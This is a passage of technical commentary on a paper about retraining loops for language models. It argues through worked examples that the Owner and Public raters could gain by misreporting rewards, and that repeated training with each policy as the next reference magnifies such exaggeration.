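The Owner's priority is a strong assumption even within the retraining loop. The paper's idealized update trains each new model to match the Owner's selection exactly. Suppose instead that the Owner's and the Public's selections counted equally in the next round, and that both sampled from large pools. The odds of one output against another would then change each round according to the sum of the two reward gaps. If the Owner values $x$ at 1 and $y$ at 0, while the Public values $x$ at 0 and $y$ at 2, $y$ would take over. The Owner could make $x$ take over instead by reporting 3 for $x$. The paper's experiments track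 where the loop converges but don't test whether either side could gain from a false report.

The long horizon alone doesn't make raters honest. Suppose a developer kept the learned rewards from the 60–40 example and trained repeatedly, using each new policy as the next reference. Training for $T$ rounds would be equivalent to training once with a KL coefficient of $\beta/T$. The policy would eventually produce B every time if raters answered honestly and A every time if they exaggerated, so repeated training would increase the effect of exaggeration on the policy.
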